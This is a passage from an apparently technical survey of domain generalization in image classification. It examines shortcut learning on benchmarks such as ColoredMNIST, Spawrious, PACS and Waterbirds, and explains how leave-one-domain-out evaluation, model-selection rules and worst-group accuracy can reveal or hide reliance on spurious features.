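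The one-to-one design pairs each breed with its own background. In the hard version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training domain and 87% in the other are in a jungle, and the rest are on a beach. Dachshunds are mostly in the mountains, Labradors in snow and corgis in the desert, with the rest on a beach. In the test domain, each breed appears only against a background that went with another breed in training. Bulldogs are in the mountains, dachshunds in snow, Labradors in the desert and corgis in the jungle. A classifier that used only the background would get every test image wrong, while random guessing would get 25% right.

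The many-to-many design links a pair of breeds to a pair of backgrounds. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds are on a beach in the first training domain and in snow in the second, while Labradors and corgis are in the mountains in the first and in the desert in the second. The background narrows the answer to two breeds, and the classifier must use the dog's appearance to choose between them. In the test domain, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds, so the background points to the wrong pair.

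In the one-to-one design, the training data contain two signs that the background is unreliable. The share of images with the usual background changes from 97% to 87%, and the beach pictures show all four breeds. In the many-to-many design, pairs of breeds are perfectly linked to pairs of backgrounds in both training domains. This link is domain-invariant but not domain-general, in the terms of the previous section, so comparing the training domains cannot expose it.

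The table shows Lynch and colleagues' results for average-loss training with two pretrained networks, the smaller ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50.

| Design | Difficulty | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Easy | 72.2% | 77.5% |
| One-to-one | Medium | 69.9% | 76.6% |
| One-to-one | Hard | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many | Easy | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Many-to-many | Medium | 51.4% | 53.1% |
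| Many-to-many | Hard | 47.0% | 58.7% |

Accuracy was 98% to 99% on new images from the training domains. It was much lower when the backgrounds switched completely, but all twelve scores in the table are still well above the 25% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that ImageNet's labels include more than a hundred dog breeds, so a network pretrained on it can already tell many breeds apart. The instructions to the image generator also asked for close-ups, which make the dog prominent.

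The errors still show that the networks used the background. In the hard one-to-one version, the most common mistake was labeling dachshunds as Labradors. Dachshunds appear in snow in the test domain, and snow was the usual background for Labradors in training. A classifier can therefore rely on a shortcut that is reversed in the test domain and still score above chance if it recognizes the object often enough.

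Lynch and colleagues chose the final pairings for each difficulty level by looking at how well average-loss training did, and they give no theoretical reason why some pairings are harder. "Hard" therefore describes the results of one training method on particular pairings, and for ResNet-50 the medium many-to-many version was harder than the hard one. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports that the official code for the many-to-many versions differs from the description in the paper, so scores from different studies may not be fully comparable.

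The scores depend on the network as well as the data. With one-to-one pairings, *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) reports 81% accuracy for a classifier based on the pretrained network DINO-v2 and 37% for one based on MoCo-v3, another pretrained network. *$A^2$* (2026) reports scores of up to 95.7% on the hard one-to-one version and 88.0% on the hard many-to-many version, using a network with 1.1 billion parameters.

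### From built datasets to natural ones

A built dataset's main advantage is that its makers know what changed between training and testing. On natural data, low accuracy in a new domain could come from blurry pictures, unfamiliar viewpoints, inconsistent labels or a reversed shortcut, and these causes are difficult to separate. The cause is much clearer in the regrouped PACS, because training on the same paintings and cartoons gives 97.6% accuracy on photographs when the links between style and label cancel. The results show that a standard network can rely on style over content even when content alone would fit all the training data.

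Salaudeen and Koyejo state in the 2024 version of their paper that they chose settings where average-loss training "fails by design". In the regrouped domains, style completely determines the label, which it never does in the original PACS. The tests do not show how often this failure happens elsewhere.

The effect of a spurious correlation depends heavily on its strength. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data. When these were extreme, models trained to minimize average loss relied on them completely and performed worse than chance after the correlations were reversed. Special training methods had a significant advantage only in these extreme cases, and even then they performed poorly.

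The choice of labels may also make the network more likely to use the shortcut. A guitar, a house and a dog have no obvious visual feature in common that a horse lacks, so the network has to learn several kinds of object to separate "urban" from "non-urban" by content. It has to learn much less to separate paintings from cartoons. In the original seven-class task, each label corresponds to one kind of object, and a difference between two styles could not distinguish all seven. Keeping the original classes and gradually varying the strength of the link between style and label would give a fairer estimate of how likely networks are to rely on style in practice.

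Naturally occurring spurious correlations may also be harder to isolate. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) contrasts datasets such as ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds, where a simple signal changes strongly, with collections like DomainBed, where the changes are subtler and involve many features at once. DomainBed is Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suite of benchmarks, which includes PACS and VLCS. A training method that removes one obvious correlation from a constructed dataset may therefore do less well on natural datasets.

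Spawrious is closer to a plausible natural case, because animals move between habitats. Lynch and colleagues imagine two groups of species that live in different regions in summer and swap regions in winter. A classifier trained on summer pictures would then be used on winter pictures in which the link between species and background is reversed. This is a thought experiment, and a complete swap is probably rare. Spawrious also tests only backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues leave other kinds of spurious feature to future work, including those that are part of the object, such as the printed label on a hard disk.

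Classifiers can rely on context in real photographs as well as in constructed datasets. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) estimates how much of a classifier's prediction comes from the regions around the object. With ordinary training, the share was 45% on Spawrious and 46% on a version of Waterbirds, but 69% on Hard-ImageNet, a set of real photographs. Hard-ImageNet's classes have strong spurious cues, so 69% is not typical of photographs in general, but it shows that a network can depend on context at least as much in real pictures as in generated ones. Ordinary test accuracy will not reveal this dependence as long as the test images show objects with their usual backgrounds.

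## How leave-one-domain-out evaluation works and what it can miss

Testing a classifier on a domain it has never seen can uncover such a dependence. Benchmarks such as PACS have only a few domains, so researchers hold out each one in turn. This is leave-one-domain-out evaluation, and each round, with one domain held out, is a fold. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz evaluate a training method as follows:

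1. Split every domain at random into a larger part (80%) and a smaller part (20%), and pick one domain to hold out.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the size of each training step, and train a network with each combination on the larger parts of the other domains.
3. Choose one of the 20 networks by a fixed selection rule, which uses the smaller parts.
4. Measure the chosen network's accuracy on the larger part of the held-out domain.
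5. Do the same for every other domain, then report each score and a summary, usually the average.

They repeat this three times with new random choices, so testing one method on the four domains of PACS means training at least 240 networks. The protocol is still standard. *DSP-Reg* (2026) and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) both hold out one domain at a time, choose networks by their accuracy on validation images from the training domains, and average the results over the folds.

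### Each fold trains a different classifier

The four PACS scores come from four networks, which were trained on different images and often with different settings. The lowest score is therefore the training method's accuracy on its worst fold, not the worst-case accuracy of any one classifier, because each network is tested on only one unseen domain.

A classifier meant for use would normally be trained on all the available domains, but no fold tests that network, and its accuracy can be very different. In ColoredMNIST, colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains, and average-loss training scores 10% in its worst fold. Across all three domains, the average agreement is 60%. A network trained on all of them would get log-odds of 0.41 from colour and 1.10 from shape, so an ideal network would follow shape and be right 75% of the time in every domain. The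 10% is still a useful warning about the method because it shows what happens when all the training domains share a shortcut.

### When a fold exposes a shortcut

According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a held-out domain is a reliable test if the spurious correlations in the training data reverse there or become sufficiently weak. ColoredMNIST makes this condition exact. Let $a$ be the average agreement between colour and label in the training domains, and $b$ the agreement in the held-out domain. An ideal average-loss classifier then has a held-out accuracy of

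$$\text{accuracy}=\begin{cases} b & \text{if } a>0.75\\ 0.75 & \text{if } 0.25\le a\le 0.75\\ 1-b & \text{if } a<0.25\end{cases}$$

Suppose $a$ is above 75%, so the classifier follows colour. If $b$ is below 75%, the fold exposes the shortcut, most clearly when the correlation reverses. If $b$ is above 75%, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the fold favours a classifier that uses the shortcut. A reversal exposes the shortcut only if the correlation in the pooled training data is strong enough for the classifier to rely on it.

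Salaudeen and Koyejo built two four-domain versions of ColoredMNIST, one with an added domain of 70% agreement and one with an added domain of 20% agreement. These versions illustrate both requirements. The table compares the scores on the 10% domain with those on the other folds. Each domain has equal weight in the training averages.

| Added domain | Held-out domain | Average agreement in training | Accuracy |
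|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 53% | 72.8% |
| 70% | 80% | 57% | 74.7% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 10% | 80% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 90% | 37% | 58.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 67.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 64.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 63% | 52.6% |

The failure remains after the 70% domain is added. Accuracy falls sharply only when the 10% domain is held out, because only then is the correlation strong in training and reversed in testing. The other three scores are close to 75%, the highest accuracy possible from shape alone.

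With the 20% domain added, the held-out correlation has the opposite direction to the training average in all four folds. Still, no score is below chance, because the training data always contain correlations in both directions, which partly cancel. The networks scored 8 to 22 points below the ideal 75% and lost most in the two folds where the remaining correlation was strongest, so they probably still used colour to some extent. But a score of 52.6% is much weaker evidence of a shortcut than 16.3%.

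The worst score differs by 36 points between the two versions, although the training method is the same. When several domains share the same reversal, the evaluation can miss a weakness that it would detect if only one domain had that reversal. Salaudeen and Koyejo connect this to theoretical work in which average-loss training has the best possible worst case when the held-out domain is equivalent to a weighted mixture of the training domains. A mixture of domains with 90%, 80% and 10% agreement can reproduce a held-out domain with 20% agreement, but if the 10% domain is held out instead, no mixture of the 90%, 80% and 20% domains can reproduce it.

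The number of training domains can also affect held-out accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of training images fixed. Their domains contain coloured digits at various rotations, and colour agrees with the label 10% to 100% of the time. In the held-out domain the digits are upright and colour is unrelated to the label, so a classifier that uses only colour scores about 50%, and one that uses shape perfectly scores 75%. With three training domains, every method they tested scored about 51%. The mildest version of CORAL, a method that makes the features of different domains statistically similar, scored 68.5% with seven domains, 72.0% with nine and 69.4% with seventeen. PACS and VLCS also leave only three training domains in each fold, although their domains differ in other ways.

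Leave-one-domain-out evaluation cannot expose a shortcut that works equally well in every domain of the benchmark. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023) describe a clear case in *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, using images of 100 Chinese characters. They divided printed fonts into three domains and trained networks to minimize average loss. Leave-one-domain-out accuracy on the printed fonts ranged from 90.1% to 99.6%, but a network trained on all three printed domains scored only 16.4% on scanned handwriting. The strokes in the printed images have a fairly uniform shade of grey, while those in the scans are very uneven. Converting all the images to pure black and white raised accuracy on handwriting to 60.6%, so the network had apparently relied on grey levels as well as on the structure of the characters.

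### Three ways to choose the settings

Even when a fold meets the condition, its score depends on how researchers choose among the 20 networks, a step called model selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat model selection as a separate learning problem because it requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. They consider a training method incomplete until its designers specify a selection rule, and DomainBed includes three such rules.

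The most common selection rule is to pool the validation images from the training domains and choose the network with the highest accuracy on them. This relies on the test domain resembling the training domains. When the 10% domain of ColoredMNIST is held out, a network that classifies by colour scores 85% on the validation images, while one that classifies by shape scores 75%. So if one of the 20 networks had avoided the colour shortcut, this rule would discard it.

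Validation on a left-out training domain repeats the leave-one-domain-out procedure inside each fold. For every combination of settings, researchers leave out each training domain in turn, train a network on the others and test it on the one left out. They then use the combination with the highest average accuracy to train a final network on all the training domains. This method assumes that training and test domains are random draws from the same population of domains.

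This rule doesn't help when the 10% domain is held out. A classifier that learns to use colour from the 90% domain scores 80% on the other training domain, and one that learns it from the 80% domain scores 90%. Colour again averages 85%, compared with 75% for shape.

The rule even does harm when the reversed domain is among the training domains. If the 90% domain is held out, the domains with 80% and 10% agreement remain. A network trained on the 80% domain predicts from colour and scores 10% on the other. A network trained on the 10% domain learns the opposite colour rule and scores 20%. Settings that let the networks learn well therefore average 15%, while settings that leave them at chance average 50%, so the rule selects settings that prevent learning. This probably explains most of the drop from 72.7% to 46.0% in the table below.

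The third rule selects the model with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the held-out domain. To limit this use of test data, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow only one evaluation per combination of settings, after the last training step. They don't regard the results as valid benchmark scores. The table shows results for average-loss training under each rule.

| Validation data | ColoredMNIST, 90% held out | ColoredMNIST, 80% held out | ColoredMNIST, 10% held out | PACS average | VLCS average | Average of seven benchmarks |
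|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Left-out training domain | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 83.3% | 76.8% | 63.8% |
| Test domain | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 87.1% | 77.8% | 68.9% |

The choice of rule changes the PACS and VLCS averages by less than 4 points, but it can have a much larger effect when a correlation reverses. Invariant risk minimization, a method that penalizes features whose best use differs between training domains, scored 10.1% on the reversed domain with the first rule and 65.2% with the third. Some of its networks must have learned mostly shape, but neither of the valid rules selected them. A reader who saw only the 65.2% could easily credit the training method alone, although selecting those networks also required labels from the test domain.

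Salaudeen and Koyejo used a selection rule that doesn't depend on accuracy. Their training method splits the features into two sets, one meant to be stable and one specific to each domain. They pick the network whose two sets are closest to statistically independent once the label is fixed, as measured on validation images from the training domains. With one version of the method, the chosen networks avoided the collapse to 10% and scored 54.7%, 60.1% and 53.0% on the three domains of ColoredMNIST. Selection on test-domain data found better networks, which scored 68.2%, 67.7% and 56.4%.

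Validation data should help if it includes enough exceptions to the spurious correlation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes experiments with very few of these exceptions. In one, on celebrity portraits, the setting with the best validation score did not do best on the test data. The study warns that, with only two exceptions in the validation set, a long search over settings may find a network that classifies both correctly by chance.

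### Testing each classifier on several unseen domains

Validating on the training domains doesn't rule out leakage either. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers may use earlier test results to narrow the range of settings before the search begins. Information from the test domain then affects which settings are considered, even if the final selection follows the rules. They propose testing each trained network on several unseen domains, because settings that suit one domain by luck are less likely to suit all of them.

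To measure the effect, they used two larger benchmarks, DomainNet and NICO++, with six domains each. The domains differ in image style in DomainNet and in context, such as grass or water, in NICO++. They divided each benchmark into two groups of three domains, trained on one group and tested on the other. They defined leakage as the accuracy of networks selected on test data minus that of networks selected on training-domain validation data. They then selected each network for use on one, two or three test domains at once.

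| Test domains | Leakage with one domain | With two | With three | Fall from one to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 points | 0.57 | 0.53 | 35% |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 points | 0.05 | 0.04 | 38% |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 points | 0.84 | 0.72 | 42% |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 points | 0.23 | 0.10 | 79% |

The direction of this result was certain in advance. If $A_d(h)$ is the accuracy on domain $d$ with settings $h$, and there are $K$ test domains, then

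$$\max_h \frac1K\sum_{d=1}^{K}A_d(h)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{d=1}^{K}\max_h A_d(h)$$

Using the same settings for all domains cannot give higher accuracy than using the best settings for each, so only the size of the drop is informative. The leaks are far smaller than the 20 points that average-loss training gained on the reversed domain of ColoredMNIST. They can still distort comparisons between methods, since no method in DomainBed's first study beat average-loss training by more than one point on average.

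Yu and colleagues therefore recommend holding out two domains at a time for DomainNet and NICO++. They still hold out one at a time for PACS and VLCS, which have too few domains to hold out two. They also recommend different pretraining to reduce another source of leakage, and their new rankings of methods reflect both changes.

Another advantage of holding out two domains is that both scores come from the same classifier, so the lower one is its worst accuracy on the held-out domains. Holding out two can also reveal a failure that the usual protocol hides. In the version of ColoredMNIST where color agrees with the label 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time, holding out the 20% and 10% domains leaves an average agreement of 85% in training. An ideal average-loss classifier would then use color and score 20% and 10% on the held-out domains. If the 90% and 10% domains are held out instead, the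 training average is 50% and the classifier uses shape. Choosing the pair well therefore requires some idea of which domains share a correlation.

### Varying the training domains

Zhang and colleagues argue that leave-one-domain-out evaluation is unreliable on its own, because it tries only one set of training domains for each test domain. They compared 18 training methods on handwritten characters, using different pairs of printed domains for training. A method that beat another with one pair often lost to it with a different pair. The rankings were mostly stable on DomainNet.

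They then added the third printed domain to each pair. All the methods improved when the new domain contained fonts that imitate handwriting, but several, including average-loss training, did worse when it contained standard or distorted fonts. Zhang and colleagues propose reporting both tests alongside the usual scores. One checks whether a method keeps its advantage when the training domains change, and the other checks whether it benefits from an extra domain unlike the test domain.

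*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains within each standard benchmark are not well separated and may overlap with the data used to pretrain large models. It instead fine-tunes CLIP (a network pretrained on captioned images) on ImageNet and tests it on a wider range of datasets, which also differ in their classes. This test is harder, but a low score could come from unfamiliar classes as well as from a shortcut.

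*DGSAM* (2025) follows DomainBed's protocol but also reports the standard deviation of accuracy across the held-out domains, since two methods with the same average can differ greatly in how much their accuracy depends on the test domain.

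## Average, worst-domain and worst-group accuracy

Leave-one-domain-out evaluation gives one accuracy for each held-out domain, and researchers usually summarize these accuracies in one or two numbers. Let $A_d$ be the accuracy on domain $d$ of the classifier trained on all the other domains, $N_d$ the number of images in $d$, and $S$ the number of domains. The last column of the table shows four common summaries of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's VLCS scores for average-loss training.

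| Summary | Formula | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Average over domains | $\bar A=\frac1S\sum_d A_d$ | 77.4% |
| Average over images | $\sum_d N_dA_d\,/\,\sum_d N_d$ | 74.7% |
| Worst-domain accuracy | $\min_d A_d$ | 63.3% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_d (A_d-\bar A)^2}$ | 14.5 points |

The average over images is lower than the average over domains because Caltech-101, the easiest domain, is also the smallest. The spread is harder to interpret because unusually good scores increase it just as unusually bad ones do. Caltech-101 accounts for 64% of the squared deviations in VLCS, so a classifier that did somewhat worse there and no better elsewhere would have a smaller spread.

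Some researchers divide by $S$ instead of $S-1$, which would give 12.6 points for VLCS. Salaudeen and Koyejo seem to have done both, since their published spreads match the formula with $S-1$ for ColoredMNIST and with $S$ for the regrouped PACS and VLCS. With three domains, dividing by $S-1$ gives a spread 22% larger, so spreads from different tables may not be comparable.

The minimum can also be taken over the training domains, using fresh images from each, but this can rank a different classifier higher than the minimum over held-out domains does. In ColoredMNIST, the colour rule gets 80% on its worst training domain and the shape rule gets 75%. On the held-out domain, where the correlation between colour and label reverses, the colour rule gets 10% and the shape rule gets 75%. Below, "worst-domain accuracy" always refers to held-out domains.

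### A higher average with the same worst domain

Salaudeen and Koyejo's results on ColoredMNIST include a clear case where average accuracy improves but worst-domain accuracy does not. One of the methods they tested was adaptive risk minimization (ARM), which trains a network to adjust to a new domain using a batch of unlabelled images. The table also includes one version of their own method, TCRI, and the expected scores of a coin toss.

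| Method | 90% held out | 80% held out | 10% held out | Mean | Spread | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 71.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% | 51.5% | 36.0 | 10.0% |
| ARM | 81.9% | 74.5% | 10.2% | 55.6% | 39.4 | 10.2% |
| TCRI (covariance version) | 54.7% | 56.4% | 50.6% | 53.9% | 3.0 | 50.6% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

ARM's mean is 4 points higher than that of average-loss training, and about five sixths of the gain comes from the domain with 90% agreement. ARM's score there is above the 75% that shape alone allows, so it must have used colour in the right direction. A batch of unlabelled images can reveal how colour and shape go together, and the training data for that fold contained both directions of the colour link. When the 10% domain is held out, the link has the same direction in both training domains, so ARM has no reversal to learn from.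 This would explain why it fails as badly as average-loss training.

ARM has a higher mean accuracy than TCRI but a lower minimum, so the choice between them depends on which measure is used. But a coin toss also has a much higher minimum than ARM, and it has the smallest spread of all. Salaudeen and Koyejo take TCRI's low spread as evidence that it uses information that is valid in all three domains. This evidence is weak for the version in the table, because its lowest score is less than a point above chance.

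### Domains and groups

A domain usually contains every label. A group is narrower, because its images share both a label and a value of the spurious feature. If $Y$ is the label and $Z$ the spurious feature, the accuracy of classifier $f$ on one group and its worst-group accuracy are

$$A_{y,z}(f)=P\big(f(X)=y\mid Y=y,\,Z=z\big),\qquad A_{\text{wg}}(f)=\min_{y,z}A_{y,z}(f)$$

If the images within each group look alike in every domain, domains differ only in how they mix the groups, and accuracy on a domain is a weighted average:

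$$A_d(f)=\sum_{y,z}P_d(Y=y,Z=z)\,A_{y,z}(f)$$

A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so worst-group accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy in every domain that mixes the same groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use the same fact in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where they consider all possible mixtures of the groups and note that the worst one consists entirely of the worst group.

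ColoredMNIST has four groups, one for each combination of label and colour. The colour rule is right on every image in two groups and wrong on every image in the other two. The rule's worst-group accuracy is therefore 0%, lower than the 10% it scores on the reversed domain, where colour and label still agree on some images. The shape rule scores 75% in all four groups.

Worst-group accuracy is no longer a lower limit on accuracy in a new domain when that domain changes how the images look. For example, a classifier can be less accurate on sketches than on any group of photographs. Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires naming the spurious feature and recording its value for each test image, whereas measuring worst-domain accuracy requires only the source of each image.

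### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to study groups, by cutting birds out of photographs in the CUB collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from the Places collection. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show the ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training data, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. Lynch and colleagues point out that Waterbirds has no unseen test domain, since all four groups (the combinations of bird class and background type) occur in training.

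A ResNet-50 trained with standard settings to minimize average loss reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images and 60.0% on the worst group. Its training accuracy was 100% in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had evidently memorized many of those 56 images without learning a rule that works on new ones.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, repeated the experiment once and published the accuracy for each group.

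| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

There are at least three ways to average these four scores. Weighting the groups by their share of the training images gives 97.0%. The average over the test images is 85.8%, because the test set shows half the birds of each class on each background. Weighting the four groups equally gives 82.1%. Sagawa and colleagues use the first method, so their 97.3% estimates accuracy on new data with the same mix as the training set. If another study reported the test-image average of 85.8%, the 11-point difference would come almost entirely from the weights.

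The first average barely changes when a classifier fails on the rare groups. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so getting all of them wrong would lower the average by 1.2 points. A classifier that used only the background would score 95%.

Sagawa and colleagues also limited how closely average-loss training could fit the data, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping after a single pass through the images. They did the same with the celebrity portraits, where the label is hair colour and the worst group is blond men (1,387 of 162,770 training images).

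| Average-loss training | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | Portraits: average | Portraits: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy falls by 3.5 points from the first row to the last, while worst-group accuracy falls by 53 points. The classifier in the last row relies almost entirely on the background. On the portraits, the strong penalty gives the highest average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is 3 points lower than with the standard settings.

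### The worst region in satellite images

Some benchmarks report the lowest accuracy over parts of the data that are neither held-out domains nor groups in the strict sense. One example is FMoW-WILDS, part of *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. FMoW-WILDS consists of satellite images with 62 categories of land or building use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. In the evaluation described in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the in-distribution comparison set has 11,327 images from 2002 to 2013, and the out-of-distribution test set has 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Researchers compute accuracy separately for Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and worst-region accuracy is the lowest of the five.

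Africa is generally the region with the lowest accuracy. All five regions appear in the training data, so Africa is not a held-out domain, although the test years are new. Comparing worst-region accuracy on recent images with average accuracy on older ones therefore mixes the effect of time with the effect of region. Separating the two also requires the accuracy on African images from the earlier period.

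Africa has the second-fewest training images, but Oceania has fewer, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. Lynch and colleagues note that label proportions differ between Africa and the other regions, and that the test does not reverse a spurious correlation from training. A low score in the worst region shows that the classifier performs badly in some places, which matters to its users whatever the cause, but it is not evidence that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

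### A constant answer can have a high minimum

Random guessing is easy to recognize in the ColoredMNIST table because its scores are all 50%. When one label is more common than the other, a classifier can score higher than that without using the image, by always giving the more common label. Accuracy on the regrouped PACS needs to be compared with this baseline, because urban subjects outnumber non-urban ones in all three domains. The first domain, for example, has 1,217 urban and 741 non-urban images, so always answering "urban" would be right 62.2% of the time.

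| Test domain | Always "urban" | TCRI (covariance version) | Average-loss training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban cartoons, non-urban paintings | 62.2% | 62.8% | 31.2% |
| Urban paintings, non-urban cartoons | 53.7% | 62.3% | 42.8% |
| Photographs | 65.1% | 65.0% | 97.6% |
| Mean | 60.3% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Minimum | 53.7% | 62.3% | 31.2% |

This version of TCRI has the highest mean and minimum accuracy of the eight methods in Salaudeen and Koyejo's comparison. A classifier that always predicted "urban" would have ranked second on both measures.

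TCRI's scores on the first and last domains are within a point of what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. The result on photographs is especially informative, because the objects there are clearly recognizable and average-loss training reached 97.6%. A network that had learned to ignore style and classify by the object should have done nearly as well.

Salaudeen and Koyejo's other results suggest the same thing. When they chose settings by accuracy on the test domain, invariant risk minimization and TCRI both got 62.8% on the first domain, with a standard error of 0.1. Two different methods should agree this closely if both gave the same answer to every picture. Choosing settings by test accuracy can even favour such a network, because a network that has learned nothing scores higher on the test domain than one that has learned a rule that is reversed there.

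In the regrouped VLCS, TCRI averaged 55.7% on Pascal VOC over three training runs, with a standard error of 9.0. A classifier that always answered "animate" would score 66.6% there, and one that always answered "inanimate" would score 33.4%. If two runs always answered "animate" and one always answered "inanimate", they would average 55.5% with the same standard error.

The evidence from the second PACS domain is less clear, because TCRI's 62.3% is well above the 53.7% for always answering "urban". The network may have used some of the content, or the class mix may have differed from the one the original counts imply. TCRI's scores on the second regrouped domains, 62.3% in PACS and 50.4% in VLCS, are within 0.1 points of what a constant answer would score on the first regrouped domain of the same benchmark, 62.2% and 50.3%. If the second domains had the same class mix as the first ones, constant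 answers would explain nearly all of this version's scores. Nothing in Salaudeen and Koyejo's description suggests such a mix, so this is a guess.

The suspicion applies only to some forms of TCRI. A version with a different measure of independence scored 35.1%, 52.5% and 68.5% on the three PACS domains. These scores do not come from constant answers, but the lowest is only 4 points above the lowest for average-loss training.

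A high minimum accuracy limits how far a classifier can rely on a reversed shortcut. If the minimum is 62.3%, a fully reversed style rule determined at most 38% of the predictions, since all of those would be wrong. A high minimum does not prove that the classifier recognizes objects, because a classifier that always gives the same answer also avoids the shortcut.

A few additional numbers would make the difference visible:

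- the score of the best constant answer on each domain;
- the average of the accuracies on the separate classes, which is 50% for any constant answer to a two-class problem;
- accuracy on fresh images from the training domains, which shows whether the network learned the task at all;
- the score of average-loss training on each domain, so that losses on the easier domains are not hidden.

A reference classifier that cannot use the shortcut also helps, where one exists. For ColoredMNIST, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on uncoloured digits and got 72.1%, a more realistic target than the theoretical 75%. Benchmark design can also reduce the problem. Spawrious has four classes of equal size, partly so that fewer answers are right by chance, and a classifier that always predicts the same class scores 25%.

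### Domains differ in difficulty

The lowest score may come from a domain that is hard for every classifier, for example because its pictures are blurry or badly labelled. A comparison of worst-domain accuracy then depends mostly on how each method performs on that one domain. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge this when they describe stable worst-domain performance as desirable "up to domain difficulty".

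One remedy is to measure each domain against a classifier trained for it. If $A_d^{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy on domain $d$ of a classifier trained on other images from the same domain, the largest shortfall is

$$\max_d\big(A_d^{\text{ref}}-A_d\big)$$

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison when they introduced PACS, although they averaged the shortfalls. The reference also has a drawback, because a classifier trained within a domain may use shortcuts that work there. In the reversed domain of ColoredMNIST, the best reference would use the reversed correlation between colour and label and score 90%, which no classifier could be expected to reach without data from that domain.

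In Waterbirds, the difficulty of the pictures explains only a small part of the gap. Kumar trained the same network again, drawing equally from all four groups, and tested it on the same images. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 57.3% to 85.8%, cutting errors by two thirds, though this was still the hardest group.

Difficulty matters most when the aim is to judge a training method. Someone deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know its actual accuracy on the relevant pictures, even if no available method does much better.

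### Small groups make the minimum noisy

The lowest accuracy across domains or groups is also sensitive to chance, particularly when the worst group is small. In another set of Waterbirds experiments, Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A standard deviation of 1.9 points implies about 640 test images in the worst group. The group is that large because they deliberately included more of the rare combinations in the validation and test sets than in the training set.

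They warn that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would probably be noisier if the validation data had the same mix of groups as the training data. Their validation set is a quarter the size of the training set, so with the training mix it would contain 14 waterbirds on land. Each image would change that group's measured accuracy by 7 points, and at a true accuracy of 60%, that measurement would have a standard deviation of 13 points.

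Noise also biases the minimum downwards, because the lowest of several scores tends to be one that noise has reduced. If a classifier had a true accuracy of 80% in each of four groups, and each group had 14 test images, the lowest score would be about 69% on average. Selecting the best-scoring model biases its score upwards. Among 20 networks that all have a true accuracy of 60% on a group of 14 images, the best would score about 84% if their errors were independent. Networks trained on the same data tend to make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller.

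*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) kept the spurious correlation in the validation data, as a random split of an ordinary dataset would. It concludes that the shortage of rare combinations makes model selection and the tuning of settings unreliable. It also argues that earlier evaluations overestimated how well correction methods work in practice, because many evaluations used validation sets with plenty of images from the rare groups.

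These problems are reasons to use larger test groups and publish standard errors, but they do not make the average a better guide to failures on rare groups. On Waterbirds, the gap between average accuracy (97.3%) and worst-group accuracy (60.0%) is about twenty times the standard deviation of the worst-group score, whereas a difference of one or two points between methods could be due to chance. Whole domains usually contain more than a thousand images, which reduces sampling noise, but accuracy can still vary between training runs. For example, the second version of TCRI had a standard error of 11.5 points on the PACS photographs.

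### Quantiles and domains that may never occur

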